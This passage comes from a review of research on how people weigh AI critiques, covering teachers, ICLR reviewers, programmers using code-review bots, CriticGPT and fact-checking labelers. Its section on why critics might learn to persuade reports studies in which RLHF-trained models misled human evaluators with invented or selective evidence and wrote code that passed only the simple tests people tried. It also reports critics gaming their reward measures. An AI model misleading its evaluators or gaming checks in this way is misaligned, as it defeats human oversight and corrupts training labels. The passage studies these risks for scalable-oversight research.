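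So the AI label made teachers correct a harsh error less, but they did not correct harsh AI grades less than lenient ones. Their final grades were further from the fair grade when the AI had been too lenient (1.81, against 1.58 when it had been too harsh), the opposite of the pattern among the video experts. The teachers' own generosity may explain this, since it would raise grades whatever the AI proposed, toward the fair 8 in the harsh case and away from the fair 2 in the lenient one. Several teachers commented that a grade should reflect illness, learning difficulties or a child's family circumstances, which a list of right answers leaves out.

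Teachers' opinions of the AI don't clearly explain why they left its harsh grade in place. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to perceived ability, reasoning that teachers leave a harsh grade alone when they think the grader is competent. Yet teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both scenarios. They also gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying what they had done.

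The label effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so those differences are uncertain. But the results are not evidence that people who are comfortable with technology are better at catching its mistakes.

The grading task was also easier to check than most critiques, because teachers could see that four of the five answers were right. Their grades were still about 1.5 points from the fair one on average. Every teacher saw a proposed grade, so the experiment can't show how much of that gap came from anchoring on the 5 and how much came from the teachers' own standards.

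### Effort and attitudes toward AI

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested directly whether people accept wrong AI output to save effort. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten figures attributed to an AI and marked each one correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored only the last seven, of which four were wrong and three were right, and used two measures:

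under-correction = wrong figures accepted / all wrong figures

over-correction = correct figures rejected / all correct figures

Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect. They rejected fewer figures, which increased under-correction but reduced over-correction. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other participants, but a fuller statistical analysis found no difference. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject any figure, right or wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment in its discussion of automation bias, but the effect of typing looks more like people saving effort, because typing made rejecting a figure more work without making the AI seem any more reliable.

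Some participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those with more favorable attitudes accepted more wrong figures, while skeptics rejected more correct ones. Skeptics were more accurate overall, but most of the figures in this test were wrong. General distrust of AI lowers accuracy when the critic is usually right. Suppose distrust leads someone to reject 10 percentage points more of both the wrong and the correct figures. Their accuracy rises by about 1.4 points if four figures in seven are wrong, but falls by 8 points if only one in ten is.

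Motivation seems to have mattered less than knowledge. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, and neither did whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. But participants caught 82% of misspelled numbers and only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone without specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be an inability to check the figures. Beck and colleagues had no group working without AI figures, so the experiment can't show whether the wrong figures made people do worse than they would have alone.

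### When everyone reads the same critique

Several labelers often judge the same item so that one person's mistake does not decide the label. This works less well if they all read the same critique. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*. They took a paper that a machine learning conference had rejected with ratings of 3, 6, 6 and 8, and gave four new people the same AI critique of it. The critique described the paper's strengths and weaknesses but gave no rating. The four people rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. On the conference's scale, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it.

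Wang and colleagues suggest that the detailed critique may have anchored all four participants near the threshold, but four people are too few to show much. Two of the four original reviewers had also given a borderline rating. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of doing so, four independent reviewers will all do it one time in 16. The study also used only one paper and one critique, with no comparison group that read a different critique or none. Two of the participants never opened the paper, so a borderline rating may have been a sensible reading of a critique that listed both strengths and weaknesses.

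The concern about shared critiques does not depend on this study. Suppose five labelers work without a critic, each is wrong on 20% of items, and the majority decides the label. The label is wrong only when at least three of them are wrong about the same item:

10 · 0.2³ · 0.8² + 5 · 0.2⁴ · 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The majority is therefore wrong on 5.8% of items, because scattered mistakes are usually outvoted.

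Now give all five the same critic. On 90% of items the critic helps, and each labeler's error rate falls to 10%. On the other 10% it makes a convincing mistake, such as inventing a bug in working code, and misleads each labeler 60% of the time. Each labeler still benefits on average:

individual error = 0.9 · 10% + 0.1 · 60% = 15%

The majority does not. Where the critic helps, three or more labelers are wrong only 0.86% of the time, but where it misleads, they are wrong 68.3% of the time:

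majority error = 0.9 · 0.86% + 0.1 · 68.3% ≈ 7.6%

Every labeler has become more accurate, and the final labels have become less accurate. Adding labelers widens the gap:

| Labelers per item | Majority error without the critic | Majority error with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 7.4% |
| Very many | Approaches 0% | Approaches 10% |

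A majority vote corrects a mistake only if fewer than half the labelers make it. If the critic misled each labeler 40% of the time instead of 60%, the majority vote of five labelers would have an error rate of 3.9%, and the critic would be worth having. In this example, the critic stops helping when it misleads each labeler almost exactly 50% of the time.

The calculation assumes that every item is equally hard and that unaided labelers make mistakes independently. It also assumes that labelers with the critic make mistakes independently once we account for whether it is helping or misleading them on an item. But people share mistakes even without AI, as all 12 experts did with the biology video. Suppose unaided labelers are wrong half the time on a difficult quarter of the items and 10% of the time on the rest. Their individual error is still 20%, but the majority of five is wrong on 13.1%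 of items. A critic that reduced this to 7.6% would be an improvement. Whether a critic makes majority labels worse therefore depends on how its mistakes overlap with the ones people already make.

The 60% figure is plausible in some settings and too high in others. In *Bias in the Loop*, people accepted 69% of the errors that required an understanding of the rules. In the teaching-video experiment, experts scored the videos first, then moved only about 4% of their ratings toward a planted error. When the AI was right, the experts tended to revise the same items. Their revisions fell on only about 15 of the 80 items with correct AI scores, which implies that around 11 of the 12 experts changed their rating on each of those 15.

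The pattern of errors matters especially when developers use the labels to train a model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which vary unpredictably across items, from systematic ones, which push labels in a particular direction. With random errors, most similar examples will still be labeled correctly. But if a critic has persuaded labelers that a certain kind of correct answer is wrong, the examples will consistently teach the model that mistake, and more data of the same kind won't fix it.

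Developers may not notice when a shared critic makes labels worse, because it can also make labelers agree more. In the five-labeler example, any two labelers agree on 68% of items without the critic and 79% with it. *JABER* (2026), which proposes a method for checking labels, treats a correct label and a shared bias as competing explanations for agreement. Dong and colleagues found that experts agreed more after seeing the AI's scores and take this as evidence that the AI helped, but seeing the same scores would have raised agreement whether or not the scores were right.

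AI assistance can also distort the tests developers use to measure models. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label the themes in quotations from community conversations, with five people voting on each quotation. People who saw suggestions from a language model were more confident in their work, and they adopted the suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. When Schroeder and colleagues used these labels as the answer key for scoring language models, the models' scores rose significantly. The task was subjective, so the new labels weren't necessarily wrong, but the scores rose because a model had influenced the answer key, not because the models had improved.

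## AI feedback to peer reviewers and programmers

In the laboratory experiments that planted errors in AI output, researchers knew which critiques people should accept. Studies of AI critics at conferences and in software projects lack this information, so they mostly measure uptake, which is how often people change their work after a critique. These studies cover far more critiques than the experiments did. In most of them, people leave the majority of AI critiques unused, but it is much harder to tell whether they are wrong to do so.

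### A trial on peer reviews

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is a large machine learning conference that received 11,603 papers for its 2025 edition. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, report a randomized trial in which an AI system criticized the reviews that its reviewers had just submitted. The system looked for three kinds of fault:

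- vague or unjustified criticism, such as calling a paper "not novel" without naming similar work
- questions or complaints that the paper already answers
- unprofessional remarks

Five instances of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced the feedback. Two separately read the paper and the review and listed faults. A third merged their lists, a fourth removed inaccurate or nitpicking items, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. The system then ran four automated tests, which checked that the feedback was constructive, addressed the reviewer, did more than restate the review and had the right format. If the feedback failed, the system started again, and after a second failure it sent nothing. None of the tests checked whether a criticism was correct, so accuracy depended on the fourth instance.

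Most of the AI's feedback asked reviewers to be more specific. It rarely claimed that a paper already answered a reviewer's question, because it could do so only if it was certain and could quote the passage. In one such case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models, and the AI pointed to a table of results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset instead.

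Thakkar and colleagues randomly assigned papers to have none, half or all of their reviews selected for feedback. The feedback arrived about an hour after the reviewer submitted a review, and only the reviewer and the program chairs could see it. Reviewers knew that an AI had written it and were free to ignore it. Of the 22,467 reviews selected, 18,946 received feedback. The system rated most of the others as already good enough.

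Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received AI feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group, so some of the updates, perhaps about a third, would have happened anyway. The control group received no message, so a plain reminder to reread the review might have produced part of the difference.

Thakkar and colleagues estimate that reviewers adopted 12,222 suggestions, about 18% of those they received. Reviewers who updated their reviews adopted around two thirds of the suggestions they received. Claude Sonnet 3.5, the same model that wrote the suggestions, produced the estimate by comparing each suggestion with the revised review. The estimate also counts very different responses as equal. One reviewer, asked to explain why an assumption was a problem, added a comparison with two earlier papers. Another copied two questions from the AI word for word.

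To find out whether the changes were improvements, two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these reviews from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the AI's suggestions. The result is good evidence that reviewers who followed most of the feedback wrote clearer reviews. It doesn't show whether the suggestions that other reviewers ignored were just as useful or were bad.

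The feedback also affected the later discussion between reviewers and authors, though only slightly:

| Average number of words | Control group | Selected for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the review before discussion | 7 | 21 |
| Authors' response to the review | 807 | 855 |
| Reviewer's replies to the authors | 110 | 116 |

Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer exchanges as a sign of engagement, but the exchanges could also have been longer because more detailed reviews gave authors more to answer. During the discussion, 31.7% of reviewers who had received feedback changed a score, compared with 30.6% of those who had not. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

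No group in the trial received the same feedback under a human name, so it can't show whether the AI label made reviewers more or less willing to revise. A larger experiment on authors has the same limit. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes sending researchers AI feedback on papers they had posted online, while a control group received nothing. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that the experiment covered 31,020 manuscripts and that the feedback raised the rate of revision within a month by 12.55% relative to the control group. Both experiments show that AI critiques can prompt people to revise finished work.

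### Why reviewers left their reviews alone

*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 reviewers who had received the ICLR feedback and interviewed nine of them. Of the 51, 78.4% said they had intended to revise their reviews and 56.9% said they had done so, about twice the rate in the trial. Reviewers who volunteered for the survey probably gave the feedback more attention than most, so the reasons they gave are more informative than these percentages.

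The most common complaint was that the feedback was generic. One reviewer objected that being told to add detail is useless without an explanation of how. Another had asked the authors for an extra experiment and explained why it was needed, but the AI told the reviewer to ask the authors why they hadn't done it. Others thought their comments were already clear enough. If the reviewers were right, they weighed the feedback correctly.

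Other reasons for not revising had little to do with the quality of the feedback. One reviewer said laziness might have been the reason. Another disliked the AI because "It's like a critic" and refused to return to a finished review. This reviewer might have reacted the same way to a human. The feedback arrived after people had submitted their reviews, so accepting it meant reopening a task they considered done.

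More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, though the correlation was modest (−0.30). It was the only clear one among several background factors that Chen and colleagues tested, so chance may have contributed. The survey did not measure the quality of the reviews, so it can't show whether experienced reviewers were overconfident or had written better reviews that needed less fixing.

Reviewers often said the tool had made their reviews clearer, but they did not find it especially helpful. Chen and colleagues explain that reviewers see their job as judging novelty and rigor, while the tool mostly improved how they expressed those judgments. A low helpfulness rating can therefore reflect what a critic comments on, even when its comments are right.

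The example email in Chen and colleagues' paper came from the conference's associate program chair. Reviewers knew an AI had written the feedback, but the conference's authority may have made them more willing to act on it than on feedback from a tool of unknown origin.

### Human and AI comments on code

Programmers usually propose a change to shared software as a pull request, which others can comment on before the project's maintainers accept it. Both humans and AI tools write these comments, so researchers can compare human and AI comments in the same projects.

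*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,486 comments by four AI tools that run automatically on the code-hosting site GitHub with 1,166 human comments from the same projects and periods. One language model classified whether each comment was specific enough to act on, and another checked whether later changes to the code addressed it. On 150 comments that people had also labeled, the models were about 92% accurate at identifying those that met both criteria.

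| Source of comments | Comments | Led to a change, share of all comments | Led to a change, share of valid comments with a clear outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1,166 | 60.0% | 79% |
| ai-pr-reviewer (comments on specific lines) | 713 | 19.2% | 26% |
| ai-codereviewer (comments on specific lines) | 169 | 6.5% | 7% |
| ChatGPT-CodeReview (comments on whole files) | 2,831 | 4.2% | 7% |
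| code-review-gpt (comments on whole files) | 773 | 0.9% | 1% |

In their discussion, Sun and colleagues describe the 60% and the range from 0.9% to 19.2% as shares of valid comments, but their tables show that these are shares of all comments. The gap is just as wide if we count only valid comments with a clear outcome, as in the last column. Across the four tools, 9.2% of these comments led to changes, compared with 79% for humans. A valid comment isn't necessarily correct, though. A confident request for an unnecessary check counts as valid because it is specific enough to act on, but a good programmer should reject it.

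Programmers acted on one AI tool's comments more than 20 times as often as another's, although GitHub posts all the tools' comments under the same generic bot account. The account name therefore can't explain the difference, and the projects and the comments themselves must account for most of it.

AI comments that consisted mostly of code led to changes 23.2% of the time, compared with 4.2% for those with no code. Human comments showed the same pattern, at 89.9% and 71.2%. Code makes a proposal precise and easy to copy, so the difference could reflect better critiques, less work for the programmer, or both. Comments also led to changes more often when a programmer had set the tool to run only on request. For ChatGPT-CodeReview, the rate was 12.8% on request and 6.8% when the tool ran automatically, perhaps because people ask for criticism when they are ready to use it.

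The programmers with the least experience in the project, who had made up to 124 previous contributions, acted on 16.1% of AI comments, while the most experienced, with more than 1,013, acted on 3.3%. For human comments, the rates were about 80% and 61%, but the 61% is based on only 28 comments. Experienced programmers may dismiss good advice, but if they make fewer mistakes, a larger share of the tool's comments on their code will be wrong.

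A programmer who rejects an AI's suggestion may accept a revised version after discussion. In one case, an AI proposed checking that a dataset's first and last entries stayed exactly the same after the program had thinned it out. A senior developer replied that rounding would make the check fail. The AI then proposed a version that allowed a small difference, and the developer accepted it. It took a conversation to separate the AI's reasonable concern from its incorrect first solution.

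Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 code review conversations from 300 projects, up to November 2025. Of the conversations started by an AI, 85 to 87% ended without a reply.

Zhong and colleagues also compared explicit suggestions, in which the reviewer supplies replacement code that the programmer can insert directly. Programmers adopted 56.5% of 25,673 human suggestions and 16.6% of 88,011 AI suggestions. A suggestion counted as adopted only if it brought the final code closer to the proposed version than to the original and the change survived in the merged software. The gap was similar for suggestions about defects (53.7% for humans, 16.7% for AI) and for improvements to working code (59.2% and 16.8%), so the AI's different mix of topics can't explain it.

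The adoption rates imply that programmers adopted about 14,500 human suggestions and 14,600 AI suggestions. Human reviewers included replacement code in 21% of the conversations they started, while AI reviewers did so in 57%. A person who writes code only when sure it is worthwhile will have a higher adoption rate than a tool that offers it routinely, even if programmers judge both fairly.

To find out why programmers passed over AI suggestions, Zhong and colleagues read a random sample of 383 rejected ones to which someone had replied:

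| Reason for not adopting the suggestion | Share |
|---|---|
| The suggestion was incorrect or would break the code | 28.7% |
| The programmer fixed the problem another way | 24.0% |
| The suggestion was unnecessary or the code already handled the issue | 16.4% |
| The programmer claimed to have fixed it, but no matching change appeared | 11.2% |
| The programmer preferred another design or style | 10.2% |
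| The programmer postponed it, or the reason was unclear | 9.5% |

In the second row, the programmer agreed that something was wrong but fixed it differently. The critique succeeded even though the suggestion failed, but this counts as a rejection in adoption rates. The first row is also less certain than it looks, because it partly reflects what programmers said about the suggestions, and someone biased against AI might call a good suggestion incorrect.

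People are probably more likely to reply when they have an objection, so the sample may not represent the majority who didn't reply. It also includes no reasons from anyone who never read the comment.

### What counts as uptake

The choice of measure can greatly change the apparent result. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied comments by three newer AI tools (Copilot, Cursor and Codex) in 341 projects. They counted 37,512 of 53,086 comments as useful. That is 71%, more than four times the adoption rate that Zhong and colleagues found.

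Comments counted as useful mainly because a person had marked the discussion as resolved. Programmers do this after fixing a problem, but they can also do it to dismiss a comment without acting on it. Counting resolved discussions therefore exaggerates how many critiques changed the code, while Zhong and colleagues' measure misses alternative fixes. The two studies also covered different tools and projects, so the difference in measures may not explain the whole gap.

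It can also be unclear who accepted the critique. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 28% of human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to AI agents, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. A programmer might read an AI's objection and tell another AI to deal with it, or forward it without reading it closely. The code would change either way, but the change would reflect a person's judgment of the critique only in the first case.

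Even a perfect count of changes would not measure discounting. Let *p* be the share of critiques that deserve a change, *a* the share of those that people accept, and *b* the share of undeserving critiques that they accept. Then:

uptake = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b*

Very different situations can produce the 16.6% adoption rate:

| Critiques that deserve a change (*p*) | Deserving ones accepted (*a*) | Undeserving ones accepted (*b*) | Uptake |
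|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 2% | 16.6% |
| 80% | 20% | 3% | 16.6% |
| 50% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% |

In the first row, the critic is poor and programmers are good at telling its good critiques from its bad ones. In the second, the critic is good but programmers reject most of its critiques. In the third, programmers can't tell good critiques from bad ones. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know which critiques were right, and they can't learn that from the adoption rate or a comparison with human reviewers.

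### Explanations other than bias

Distrust of AI may be part of the reason programmers act on fewer AI comments, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. At the call center, employees corrected 23% fewer mistakes when they knew that an AI had written the feedback. A reduction of that size would lower the adoption rate for human suggestions from 56.5% to about 44%, still far above the 16.6% rate for AI suggestions. Programmers might react more strongly than call center employees, but there is also evidence for the other explanations.

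AI comments may matter less than human ones. A human reviewer with limited time mentions the problems that seem worth fixing, while Sun and colleagues found that most tools comment on every change whether or not it needs one. A developer quoted in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said colleagues had complained that an AI reviewer was "way too verbose". Comparing AI and human suggestions within a category such as defects doesn't remove this difference, since a crash that affects every user and a rare display error are both defects.

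Tools also repeat objections. Of the 16 tools that Sun and colleagues examined, 11 reviewed the entire pull request again on every run. If a programmer considers an objection once and rejects it for a good reason, but the tool raises it four more times, the data will contain five rejections.

Some AI comments are wrong or useless because the tool lacks context. ChatGPT-CodeReview worked from the changed code and a short, generic prompt, and some of the tools' comments were little more than notices that context was missing. Human reviewers know why a project avoids a certain library or renamed a component last month. Programmers adopted 75.8% of the human suggestions that shared such knowledge, but AI tools rarely made suggestions like these.

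Ignoring a bot also has few social consequences. A human reviewer may be waiting for an answer, may have the power to block the change, and will probably work with the programmer again. In *Level Up!*, 45% of the surveyed developers reported frequently seeing AI comments that the code's author had not interacted with, and 23% sometimes saw them go unanswered when a response seemed necessary. Programmers may believe an AI comment is right and still ignore it, because nobody will be offended or ask about it later.

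The age of the tools matters too. Among valid comments in Sun and colleagues' data, 5.4% of those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models led to changes, compared with 12.6% of those from its GPT-4 models. Within ChatGPT-CodeReview alone, the figures were 5.5% and 16.4%. But a better model did not guarantee more uptake. All of code-review-gpt's comments came from GPT-4 models, and only 1.1% of the valid ones led to changes. These models are several generations old, and even Zhong and colleagues' newer data end before 2026, so the adoption rates in both studies are a poor guide to how programmers treat the best current AI critics.

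A programmer who ignores an AI comment because it is trivial, repeated or uninformed is right to give it little weight. One who skips a good comment because no colleague will mind is discounting it, even if they have a high opinion of AI. Better critiques would address the first problem, while the second might call for a rule that someone must answer each serious comment.

### An experiment that could separate them

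An experiment could distinguish these explanations by varying a comment's named author independently of its content. Researchers would collect human and AI comments on real pull requests and have experts who don't know the source judge whether each comment is correct and how much it matters. They would rewrite the comments in a common style, remove duplicates, and deliver them at the same speed. Each programmer would then receive comments on their own code, labeled at random as coming from a colleague or an AI.

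A test of how an AI label affects programmers' responses to review comments should include both right and wrong comments. This would show whether the label improves their judgment, by lowering acceptance only of wrong comments, or just makes them more cautious, by lowering acceptance of both equally. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues that used part of this design, showing 385 developers correct and incorrect code revisions labeled as human or AI and recording which ones they accepted. A test of critiques would also need to use comments on the programmers' own code.

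To measure social cost, the researchers could require half the programmers to answer every comment and let the rest ignore comments freely. The competing explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation for lower uptake of AI comments | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Programmers distrust AI | Uptake falls under the AI label, even when they must answer |
| Ignoring a bot has no social cost | Uptake falls under the AI label, but much less when they must answer |
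| AI comments are less important or lack context | Uptake depends on who really wrote the comment, whatever the label |
| The tools are old | Uptake rises with comments from newer models, under either label |

Testing the effect of repetition would require a separate comparison in which some programmers see the same comment more than once. Researchers should also count alternative fixes as successes and record whether people read the comments.

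False labels raise practical and ethical problems, and programmers may not believe them. Nearly half of the people told that a teaching assistant had written their coding feedback didn't believe it. Researchers could instead use faults that a human and an AI had each found independently, so that either label would be true, as in Logg and colleagues' experiments. But faults obvious enough for both to find may be the easiest to check, which would give the label less chance to affect how people judge the feedback.

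If responses were independent, the experiment would need roughly 250 comments under each label to detect a fall in uptake from 56.5% to 44%, the drop that the call center result would predict. It would need more in practice because several comments would go to the same programmer, though still a tiny fraction of the 88,011 AI suggestions that Zhong and colleagues counted, all of which were correctly labeled as AI.

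## AI critics for people who check model outputs

A programmer can ignore an AI's comment and leave the code as it is, but a labeler who ignores one still has to give a verdict, which developers may use to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, labelers rate or compare a model's answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, then adjust the original model to produce answers that score well. If labelers regularly approve a certain kind of mistake, the model can learn to make it.

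RLHF relies on people to judge answers they might not have been able to write. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that this gets harder as models improve, because their remaining mistakes are subtler. Developers can help labelers by showing them an AI critic's critique next to the answer or giving it to them as a draft to edit. They can also run the critic on answers that labelers have already approved and ask for a second look at those it flags. These methods are part of scalable oversight, which aims to let people judge the work of AI systems that are more knowledgeable or capable than they are.

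### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model at OpenAI to critique summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Labelers wrote down every fault they could find in a summary, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the model. Labelers who saw critiques found about 50% more faults. When a model had written the summary, they found at least one fault in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for labelers working alone, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

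Labelers could also have reported more faults because they believed false critiques. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw, and record the flaw. Labelers found the recorded flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the critiques from assisted labelers valid, compared with 73% of those from unassisted labelers.

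Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. The proportion of invalid critiques therefore hardly changed. Labelers edited only 15% of the model critiques they used.

The critiques also helped less when labelers had to choose the better of two answers, a judgment often used in RLHF. Human-written critiques made individual labelers agree more with the majority verdict of five others. The model's critiques produced only a small improvement, which could have been due to chance.

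### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI used RLHF, the method used to train ChatGPT, to train a code critic called CriticGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs hard to find, the contractors were supposed to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

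The same contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each critique caught the inserted bug, missed anything serious, invented problems or raised trivial ones (nitpicks). They also gave each critique an overall score. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Inserting bugs into the code gave contractors a specific error to check for. They agreed with each other much more about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. AI critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

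On bugs that had occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time and to human-written ones 62.8% of the time. Both round to the best-known figure for CriticGPT, 63%, which OpenAI's announcement gives for the comparison with ChatGPT and the paper's abstract gives for the comparison with people. On inserted bugs, which resembled CriticGPT's training data, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

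A preference for one critique over another doesn't show how well people use critiques. McAleese and colleagues therefore also gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a draft they could edit, and compared the resulting critiques with those from people and CriticGPT working alone. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review.

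| Who wrote the critique | Real problems caught | Invented problems and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | More than people alone | Most |
| People editing CriticGPT's draft | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |

Contractors mostly filtered CriticGPT's comments, keeping some and deleting others, and less often added their own. They must have been able to tell good comments from bad to some extent, because they removed some invented problems without losing many of the real ones CriticGPT had caught. But they still left in more invented problems than people wrote when working alone.

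In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "safedir". CriticGPT found a real security hole. The function checked only how the file's path began, so a folder with a similar name could get past it. CriticGPT also flagged that the function opened files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else. A labeler filtering these comments should keep the first and delete the second.

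McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a labeler had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

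This comparison probably exaggerates how much the critiques helped people see flaws. The 24% comes only from answers that the critic had flagged, which were more likely to be faulty anyway. Without an independent record of which answers were flawed, we also can't rule out that some reviewers believed a false critique. OpenAI acknowledges that labelers sometimes make mistakes after seeing problems the critic has invented. A fairer test would show the same flagged answers to some reviewers with the critique and to others without it.

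In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques helped people reach correct verdicts. Contractors saw two programs written for a difficult programming contest, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help significantly. The researchers had to sample many attempts from ChatGPT to find programs this hard to tell apart, and they suspect that a single attempt at a critique was not enough to find the flaws.

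They also warn that a critic could give labelers the same new biases, as in the earlier majority-vote example, where sharing a critic made each labeler more accurate but made the final labels less accurate.

### Why a critic might learn to persuade

Training an AI critic on people's preferences rewards critiques that seem good to the rater, whether or not they are right. Rewarding the critic for the number of its claims that people accept creates the same problem.

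Suppose 60% of a critic's claims are right, and labelers accept 90% of the right claims and 50% of the wrong ones. Labelers then accept 74% of all its claims. If training makes the critic more accurate, so that 70% of its claims are right, the overall acceptance rate rises to 78%. If training instead makes the wrong claims more convincing, so that labelers accept 70% of them, the overall rate rises to 82%. A critic rewarded for the share of its claims that labelers accept would gain more from the second change, even if no one intended it to mislead.

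Inserted bugs are a partial safeguard, because the person who inserted a bug can't easily be fooled about whether a critique found it. But a critique usually contains several comments, and the others may have no known answer. Training seems to have helped CriticGPT, which invented fewer problems than ChatGPT, although McAleese and colleagues describe its rate of invented problems as still quite high.

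The clearest evidence that training on human approval can make models more persuasive comes from a study of their answers rather than their critiques. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but barely changed how often the models were right.

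People also became worse at spotting mistakes. They approved the question-answering model's wrong answers 41% of the time before the model was trained on task-specific human judgments and 65% of the time afterwards. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. In programming, training led to code that passed the simple tests people tended to try but failed on harder inputs and was more difficult to read.

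A critique is an argument too, so similar training could teach a critic to defend a false accusation with selective evidence. But critiques may be easier to check than the answers in that experiment, because each one points to a particular fault. These results don't show how large the effect would be for critics. To find out, researchers would have to measure how often people accept a critic's false claims before and after the critic is trained on approval.

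Experiments with automated rewards show that critics do exploit whatever measure they are trained on:

- In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for covering the points in human critiques learned to write far too many critiques. When the researchers switched to a measure that also took precision into account, it eventually learned to repeat the same critique.
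- In *Critique-RL* (2025), a critic rewarded for helping another model correct its wrong answers became more aggressive, which increased the risk of turning right answers into wrong ones.

Developers could instead reward a critic for being right, if they know the correct answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares two rewards of this kind. A model rewarded for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well. When the reward depended on convincing an AI judge of the correct verdict, the model improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or too hard to persuade. A critic therefore needs some persuasive skill even when it is right, so persuasion is hard to train away entirely.

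### Sending uncertain items to people

Google DeepMind's experiments on fact-checking are the most detailed test of what AI output labelers should see. Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written in reply to real users. Trained fact-checkers had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The AI assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, divided each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. An "inaccurate" verdict with reasons is a critique, and an "accurate" verdict is an endorsement.

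The AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time. People recruited online, working without the AI, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% when several of them decided by majority vote. On these figures alone, it would be sensible to let the AI do all the checking.

But the AI was much better on some sentences than others, and its consistency across repeated attempts helped identify which. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts, and took the most common verdict. They used the share of attempts that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote among people was right 71.3% of the time.

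The researchers therefore kept the AI's verdict on the other 1,638 sentences and used people's verdicts on these 280, which raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain is probably a little overstated, because they chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

### Ten ways to show the same fact-check

Jain and colleagues then tested whether an AI could help people on the sentences where the AI had done worse than people. They split new participants into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without the AI, eight saw different parts of its output, and one saw two complete outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. The groups that saw the AI's quotations or reasoning also saw its search results.

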